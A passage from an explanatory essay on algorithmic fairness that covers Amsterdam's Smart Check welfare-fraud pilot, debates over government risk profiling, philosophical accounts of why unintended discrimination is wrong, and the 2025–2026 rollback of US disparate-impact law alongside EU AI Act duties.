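In tests, this nearly equalised the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. But full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and that difference widened. The gap in how often flags were wrong also grew. The impossibility theorems rule out meeting all the criteria at once when base rates differ, but more informative data can sometimes reduce several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

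Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city began a live pilot that scored nearly 1,600 applications, and the pattern of bias changed again.

| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged? | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
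| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot. The published accounts don't say how many people this percentage is based on, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. For example, if the applicants had been 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the city can't tell whether the gap comes from chance or bias, it also can't promise that the model is fair.

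The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. This was probably partly because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a score of 0.56 was accurate for a population in which half the cases deserve investigation. The evidence behind that score multiplies the odds by 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of cases deserve investigation, the same evidence raises the chance from 7% to just 9%. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

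In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Was the experiment worth trying?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's tests had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

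The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. It persuaded the city to drop age and several other features, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, was not surprised by the pilot's results. When the journalists asked about bias among caseworkers, she said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory too.

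Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off, and that fixing this could leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. The results for parents partly support his objection. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

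The officials have a good case that the experiment was careful, since they tested the model before relying on it, published what it used and stopped when it failed. But that doesn't answer the council, which objected to profiling welfare applicants at all. A better pilot result would have met the officials' standard, but it would not have resolved the council's objection.

### Stop profiling or write rules for it?

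The same disagreement reached national politics on 7 May 2026, when the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the Dutch government to end its current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab co-chaired the inquiry, and Amsterdam had consulted his research laboratory on Smart Check. In *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), an interview published by the University of Amsterdam, he says the government must show that profiling works and does not discriminate before resuming it. According to *Commission*, an article in the Delft student newspaper Delta, the commission's final report repeated the call and cited a scandal in which officials checking student grants had mainly investigated students from migrant backgrounds.

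Ghebreab recommends random checks or, where possible, checking everyone, and says that research finds random sampling at least as effective as profiling. That may be true when the profile is poor, but it is doubtful as a general rule. If 7% of applications deserve investigation, 100 random checks will find about seven that do and bother about 93 people for nothing. Amsterdam's caseworkers probably did considerably better. A stronger argument for random checks is that they spread the inconvenience evenly and don't treat anyone as a suspect.

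Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and asks all states to ban risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It argues that no technical method can remove the bias, because data about people always reflect the society that produced them. Smart Check is evidence that removing bias is difficult, but one failed pilot can't establish that it is impossible. The ban would allow some targeted checks. Amnesty defines profiling as suspicion based mainly on group probabilities rather than on a person's own conduct, so an official could still query an application because its figures didn't add up.

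In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a guideline to help public bodies judge whether a profiling algorithm is fair. TNO, a research organisation that helped write the guideline, describes it in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination completely, partly because it can be established only after it has happened. She finds it difficult to say whether governments should therefore stop profiling, and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud.

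### Complaints that need no comparison

A parent whom the tax authority falsely accused can object without knowing how it treated anyone else. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguished between cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare and cases where it doesn't. American constitutional law has a similar distinction between equal protection and due process. Some philosophers would call the parent's complaint a matter of justice rather than fairness, but the grounds for objecting are the same either way.

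The most basic complaint is that the accusation was false. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and that a model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 24 fraudsters and 97 honest people, so about four out of five flags are false. Even if the model had exactly these rates in every ethnic group, those 97 people would still be innocent. They can't demand a system that never makes mistakes, since no method of checking could provide one, but they can demand that the authority respond to a flag by reading their file rather than by stopping their payments.

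Another complaint is that nobody explained the decision to the Dutch parents. They could not plan, challenge mistakes or hold the institution to account. Kate Vredenburgh includes all three in what she calls informed self-advocacy, and she argues that people have a right to an explanation because they need one to advocate for themselves in this way.

A more transparent model would have given the parents only part of the explanation they needed. It could have shown why a family was selected, but not why the authority wanted its money back. Even the officials who used the model couldn't see how it worked, but they could still have told a parent that a signature was missing, and they refused to. Smart Check's method could have explained the selection, for example by showing that an applicant's score was high because she had three registered addresses. She would still be entitled to ask why having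 three addresses should count against her, which a list of contributions to a score can't explain.

Parents also had no real chance to answer the accusation. They could go to court, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the authority's own rule of demanding full repayment over small errors.

The last complaint is that no one took responsibility. Officials were involved throughout the childcare cases, but the official who reviewed a file didn't know why the model had selected it. Officials also used the €3,000 rule to decide whether a parent had acted deliberately, without looking at what she had done. Amsterdam planned human review better. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make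 the decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

Equal treatment would not have answered any of these complaints, because the tax authority could have treated people equally by falsely accusing Dutch citizens at the same rate and refusing them explanations and appeals too. Equal treatment might have helped indirectly, since politicians might have acted sooner if more of their voters had received the same letters, but that is a guess. Conversely, a Ghanaian mother who received an accurate decision, a clear explanation and a prompt hearing could still have objected that the authority checked her because of her nationality.

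### Is algorithmic fairness a category error?

Narayanan gives the Dutch scandal as an example of harm caused by a lack of procedural protections such as explanations and appeals. He thinks these protections are harder to win than statistical corrections because they require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. He writes that vendors promise full automation, but when errors appear they point to fine print that requires a human to make every final decision.

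He argues more broadly that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including its officials, its rules and the people it affects. He therefore considers it "effectively a category error" to call the statistics of a score fair or unfair. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he argues, we would still have to decide whether a court may jail people for crimes they haven't committed. He also thinks scholars can't settle how much disparity is acceptable, because that is a question for democratic politics. In Amsterdam, city council members learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

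Narayanan also argues that bias audits can shield ineffective products from scrutiny, and he suspects this has happened with hiring software. One product that assesses video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

A useless tool can pass a fairness audit. A program that flags 10% of applicants at random has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 90% in every group, so it satisfies both equalized odds and statistical parity even though its flags are unrelated to fraud. The random checks that the State Commission recommends have the same statistics, but they are honest because nobody presents being selected as evidence against an applicant.

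The usual reply is that disparities can be measured, can support a legal claim and have led to corrections. Narayanan accepts much of this, and credits the algorithmic fairness movement with putting pressure on companies and governments. He mentions changes to Facebook's ad-targeting system and to a British police tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods, but thinks such successes are rare. Still, the improvements to the hospital score and the face-analysis products were substantial, and both began when somebody compared error rates or illness between groups. In Amsterdam, an official stopped a system because of measurements of its bias and accuracy, although its builders wanted to continue.

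The disagreement is also narrower than the phrase "category error" suggests. Narayanan and his co-authors have written that differences in error rates are meaningful diagnostics, which may reveal that the whole system discriminates, but that nobody should treat equal error rates as a target. The Dutch odds ratios served as such a diagnostic. They covered the blacklist and the anti-fraud team as well as the model, so they measured how the institution treated people, not only how the model scored them.

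Together with earlier investigations, they were also enough for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to presume indirect discrimination. When a parent of foreign descent brings a case to the Institute, the tax authority therefore has to prove that it did not discriminate. The presumption does not help a parent of Dutch descent who lost her home over the same missing signature.

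## Disparate-impact law: can a bias nobody intended be a wrong?

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could presume indirect discrimination without showing that any official had meant to harm people of foreign descent. American law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, which covers rules that disadvantage one protected group much more than others, whatever the intent. The doctrine matters for scoring systems because a program has no motives and its builders seldom mean to exclude anybody. Courts have applied it to employers since 1971. Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning it, largely on the ground that an unintended disparity isn't discrimination.

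### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used to give Black employees only its worst-paid jobs. It later required a high-school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test for the better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, according to census figures the Supreme Court cited. Yet employees with neither a diploma nor a test result were already doing the better jobs well.

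In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote this disparate-impact doctrine into the statute in 1991.

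Duke Power may not have been as innocent as the lower courts thought. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, notes that the company introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The memo uses this to argue that *Griggs* was really about concealed intent, and it reads the court's reference to Aesop's fable of the stork and the fox the same way. The stork can't drink milk from a shallow dish, and the memo holds that the offer of milk was discriminatory because whoever made it knew and wanted this. But the stork goes hungry whatever the host intended, and the court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

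### The steps of proof

A plaintiff starts by showing that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

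Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men. The rule would be hard to justify for a clerk but easy for a warehouse worker who lifts 100-pound crates all day. Even then, a woman the warehouse turned away might win a disparate-impact claim if it already owned a hoist that did the lifting just as well.

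Federal agencies generally treat a disparity as evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. Suppose an employer's software invites 120 of 400 white applicants and 44 of 200 Black applicants to an interview. Their selection rates are 30% and 22%. The second rate is about 73% of the first, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 80%.

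| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview software | 120 of 400 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 0.73 | Yes |
| Small firm | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 | Yes |
| Very large firm | 60,000 of 100,000 (60%) | 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) | 0.83 | No |
| Background check | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 0.95 | No |

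The small firm fails because of one person, while the very large firm passes despite a gap that can't be due to chance. Under the guidelines, agencies should also consider statistical significance, which addresses both problems. In the last row, Black applicants are twice as likely as white applicants to fail the background check, but the ratio of pass rates hides this because nearly everyone passes.

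The rule can also protect men. When Rozado made language models choose between a man and a woman with comparable CVs, they picked the woman 56.9% of the time, so the men's selection rate was 0.76 times the women's.

A legal case therefore begins with a test close to statistical parity, which fairness does not require of predictions. This makes sense if the disparity is only a warning sign that the employer must explain. Amazon's résumé models would have been hard to defend at that point if they had learned to predict recruiters' choices rather than job performance. An employer could usually defend a program that accurately predicted good work, even if past injustice explained why fewer members of one group did well. The doctrine therefore offers little help to someone whose low credit score is accurate.

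### Banning motives and banning effects

Title VII also bans disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection bans only disparate treatment. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate this guarantee simply because it affects more people of one race.

A score that uses race as an input is disparate treatment, while a score like the hospital's, built on costs by people who never thought about race, could only be disparate impact. If the law banned only intentional discrimination, a company could also protect itself by never comparing its results by race, because a court would then have no knowledge from which to infer intent.

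An employer that does look at the results can't simply adjust them. The 1991 act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also outlawed race-norming, so a company that may be liable for a racial gap in its test results has to find a better test rather than give each race its own pass mark.

### What would be wrong without a motive

A court can hold an employer liable for an unintended effect without explaining why the effect is morally wrong. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, which differ on what the wrong is and who is responsible for it.

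Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that the basic wrong of discrimination is a failure in how people deliberate. They fail to give another person's interests their proper weight, or to treat her as an individual who makes her own choices. A program can't respect anyone, so the fault has to lie with the people who built or used it. This account fits the Dutch tax authority well, because its officials investigated every applicant of Ghanaian nationality when they suspected only some of them, and presumed bad intent from the size of a debt. It doesn't fit the makers of the hospital score, who followed their industry's normal practice and apparently held no one in contempt. Eidelson bases the objection in such cases on the harm that discrimination does.

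Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applies a modified version of this theory to scoring systems. On this version, a rule against women is objectionable when a rule against people called Jamila may not be, because only the first feeds an existing stigma. But if part of the wrong is the message a decision sends, then discrimination that nobody finds out about may, in limited circumstances, be morally neutral. Sahlgren accepts this and argues that secrecy is wrong for other reasons, such as the damage it does to trust and accountability, though that is little comfort to a parent who lost her benefits and never learned that a score was involved.

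Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as less than moral equals from a position of some power. Whether an act demeans depends on what it expresses, and that is determined by history and convention rather than intent, just as a speaker can insult someone without meaning to. The face-analysis products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested often classified darker-skinned women as men. Racist caricature has long denied Black women their femininity, so a Black woman could reasonably find this error degrading, while a white man whom the software mistook for a woman would probably be only annoyed. On this account, the company that sells the product is responsible even if every engineer there is horrified by the error. The account is harder to apply to a credit refusal, which expresses very little to anyone.

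Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *The Badness of Discrimination* (2006) that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and that a harm counts for more if it falls on people who are already badly off. This view fits the hospital score, because sick Black patients missed out on extra nursing whether or not anyone despised them. Both the manufacturer and the hospital contributed to the harm, though how far to blame them is a separate question. The difficulty is choosing a baseline, since Black patients lost many places compared with a programme that selected by illness but gained some compared with no programme at all.

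Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), thinks discrimination can wrong people in more than one way. It can subordinate them, marking their group as inferior across many parts of life. It can deny them something they need to be equal members of society. And it can take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions without having to treat one's race or sex as a drawback. For example, a woman who knew about Amazon's résumé models would have to wonder whether to mention that she had captained the women's chess club, while a man would list his chess club without a thought. She loses this freedom even if she gets the job. Moreau holds that people who discriminate unintentionally may still be negligent, so Amazon would have been at fault if it had relied on the models without checking them.

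Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how algorithms distribute benefits and burdens, and too little on the social structures that put people in such different positions. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that many people acting lawfully and reasonably can together produce an injustice. Thin credit files are a clear case, since lenders together keep them thin although none does anything unusual. On this view, everyone who takes part in the system shares responsibility, in the sense of a duty to help change it rather than blame. This avoids the search for a culprit, but each person can easily leave a shared duty to the others.

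These accounts give different answers partly because several parties make decisions about a scoring system. For the hospital score, the manufacturer chose the target, the hospital bought the software, and doctors decided whom to enrol. None of them seems to have known about the disparity before researchers measured it. After that, the manufacturer knew and had an easy remedy. If it had kept selling the old version, it could no longer have said that nobody chose the result. Blame for an unintended bias seems to depend mostly on what someone knew or should have checked, and on how easily they could have changed it.

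### The case for requiring intent

In its memo, the Office of Legal Counsel starts from the wording of Title VII, which bans discrimination "because of" race or sex, a phrase that concerns an employer's reasons. The office argues that virtually every qualification has an adverse effect on some protected group, so a law that condemned effects alone would put nearly every employer under suspicion. It concludes that a disparity should lead to liability only where the disparity strongly suggests that someone discriminated on purpose.

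The argument also has a moral version. Duke Power also turned away white men without diplomas. If the requirement was pointless, it was equally pointless for them, so it is hard to see how the company wronged a Black applicant but not a white one. Zimmerman and Zhang posed the same puzzle in Toronto.

In *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, replies that the doctrine has only ever prohibited practices that cause disparities and lack a good business reason, not disparities alone. The center adds that removing such a practice helps everybody it excluded. For example, if an employer stops checking credit histories, the change also helps white men who once missed a student loan payment.

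This answers the charge that nearly everything would be illegal, but not the moral question of why the law should single out barriers that fall mainly on one race if pointless barriers are bad for everyone. Moreau's idea of subordination offers the best answer. The diploma rule was one piece of bad luck for a white man in North Carolina, but a Black man there had usually been to an inferior segregated school and also faced barriers in housing, voting and other jobs. By adding another barrier, the company helped keep a whole group at the bottom. This answer is less convincing when a disparity has no such history, as when alphabetical order causes it.

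The memo would leave the three steps of proof in place but make them much harder for plaintiffs.

| | Usual reading | The memo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | The plaintiff shows that the practice causes the disparity | The same, with enough facts to make it plausible from the start of the lawsuit |
| The employer's reason | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and necessary | A rational link is enough, and tests and background checks count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
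| The alternative | The plaintiff can win by showing one | The plaintiff must always show one, and loses if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable" |

Few lawsuits over hiring software would survive this standard. A program that searches thousands of features will nearly always find one with a rational link to the job, and rejected applicants can't see which features it used. According to the memo, though, refusing an alternative with no drawbacks does suggest a discriminatory motive. That could matter more for software than it did for diplomas, because an engineer can train hundreds of models on the same data and look for one that is equally accurate and rejects fewer women. Plaintiffs would need the company's data to do the same.

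### Hidden quotas

According to the memo, the threat of liability pushes employers to hire by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and white candidates did much better than the others. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. The firefighters who lost their chance of promotion sued and won, because the city had acted on race without strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit it feared.

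The worry is realistic. The employer in the first row of the table could reach the four-fifths ratio by inviting four more Black applicants, and nobody outside the company would know. That would be far cheaper than a study proving that its software predicts good work.

Defenders of the doctrine can answer that the law punishes this shortcut, as it did in *Ricci*. They can also answer that an employer doesn't need a quota if it can drop a useless requirement, as Duke Power could have. The manufacturer of the hospital score reduced a large disparity without using race, by predicting illness as well as cost.

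The memo's reply is that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If that were right, the same correction could be lawful for a company that wanted a better measure of illness and unlawful for one that wanted to treat more Black patients. In the hospital case, people wanted both, and they discovered that the measure was bad by comparing patients of different races. A rule that made such comparisons legally risky would protect some faulty scores as well as sound ones.

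### Does correcting a model make it less truthful?

An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 raised another objection, that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects. If 30% of one group and 20% of another will default, a lender that reports 25% for both underestimates the first group's risk and overestimates the second's.

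Whether a correction does this depends on what it changes. A lender that keeps the estimates of 30% and 20% but lends to more people has changed its policy, and the estimates are as accurate as before. A hospital that switches from predicting cost to predicting illness can be just as accurate about illness. If the records are distorted, as arrest records may be, a model that departs from them could be closer to the truth.

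The objection does apply to some methods, such as Amsterdam's reweighting of its past cases. Scores from a system trained this way no longer reflect the risks in the original records. The city may have had good reasons for this, but it should describe the result as a rule for sharing out investigations rather than an estimate of anyone's risk.

### Is calling an algorithm biased an imposition?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, November 2025) objects to the accusation of bias itself. Calling an algorithm biased usually implies that someone must fix it, stop using it or compensate those it hurt. When a regulator, an ethics committee or a campaign makes the accusation, it is a moral demand backed by some power. The paper argues that such a demand is authoritarian unless nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it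 would persist between people who reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and care about acting rightly. The objection doesn't apply to a seminar discussion or to a chief executive deciding about her own company's product.

According to the paper, most accounts of algorithmic bias fail this test because they assume egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself. Suppose trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease, and new software would detect 97% of cases in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. A strict egalitarian would forbid the software because it creates an inequality. A moderate egalitarian would allow it but count the inequality against it. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone has enough would see nothing wrong, and nor would a libertarian, who objects only to force and deception. The paper concludes that nobody should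 publicly call this software biased. If it detected only 89% of cases in group M, using it on everyone would be wrong on all these views, because group M would get worse care than trained staff already provide. Even the libertarian would object, since patients expect that standard and would have been deceived.

The paper also argues that people can add to an injustice without acting wrongly. Taylor Swift's ticket sales may widen inequalities that come partly from prejudice about race and looks, but she does nothing wrong by selling tickets. In a variant of the eye-disease example, members of group M attend screening less often because discrimination has pushed them into insecure work and they can't afford the time off. Of every 1,000 patients whom staff refer to a specialist, 73 belong to group M. With the software, staff would instead refer about 1,109 patients, including about 79 from group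 M. The group's share would fall from 7.3% to 7.1%, even though more of its members would get treatment. Reasonable people can deny that a diagnostic tool, or the doctor using it, is responsible for putting that right.

The paper therefore proposes that an algorithm is biased against a group only if three conditions hold:

1. It is less accurate for that group.
2. Its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of distributive justice.
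3. Nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused this by shirking their responsibilities.

The eye-disease example is persuasive because banning the software would cause more people in both groups to lose their sight. But an egalitarian can agree and still ask the makers to improve the software for group M.

The general principle is harder to accept, because it restrains a score's critics but not the people who use the score. A welfare office that suspends a family's payments exercises far more power than an activist who calls its model biased, and the family may reasonably disagree with the theory of justice behind the model. If coercive demands need a justification that everyone can accept, so does the office's demand for repayment. Many philosophers also reject the principle, so it may not meet its own standard.

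The first condition is also a problem. The paper condemns the literacy tests that officials once used to stop Black Americans from voting, but a literacy test can be equally accurate for everyone. The old hospital score predicted cost about equally accurately for both races, so it counts as biased only if someone first decides that it should have predicted illness.

The paper is less permissive about credit than it first appears. It notes that libertarians object to wealth obtained by force, and that some American fortunes go back to slavery and to laws that kept Black people out of markets. So even a libertarian might regard the present wealth gap as unjust. It is still an open question whether a lender shirks a responsibility by leaving the gap in place, and the same doubt applies to Hellman's argument about compounding injustice.

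### The law in December 2026

An executive order of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to drop the disparate-impact theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department stopped applying it to schools in July 2026.

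The memo on Title VII followed on 9 June 2026. Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the memo changes neither the statute nor the court decisions that interpret it, and that workers can still sue. Law firms disagree about which agencies the memo binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says that it binds every federal agency. The memo explicitly excludes age discrimination, so it does not address the age claims against Workday.

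The Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, were still in effect when the memo appeared. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. The commission has also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

Lending has changed more because the government rewrote a binding regulation. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule also stops lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been one way to reach people whom ordinary scores exclude. It took effect on 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal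 Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., that seeks to overturn the rule. On 29 October two more organisations sued in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Some states have kept or extended their own bans on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules for lenders. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait.

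Colorado went furthest in 2024 with an act aimed specifically at algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. As passed, the act required developers and users of systems that help decide on jobs, loans, housing or health care to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. This is a negligence standard, much like Moreau's, and it extends responsibility beyond the employer or lender who makes the final decision. In August 2025 legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to rewrite it.

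The European Union bans indirect discrimination in employment and several other fields. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Their makers must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process data on people's ethnicity to detect and correct bias, because comparing how a system treats two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. Makers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such a system, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Most of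 these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.
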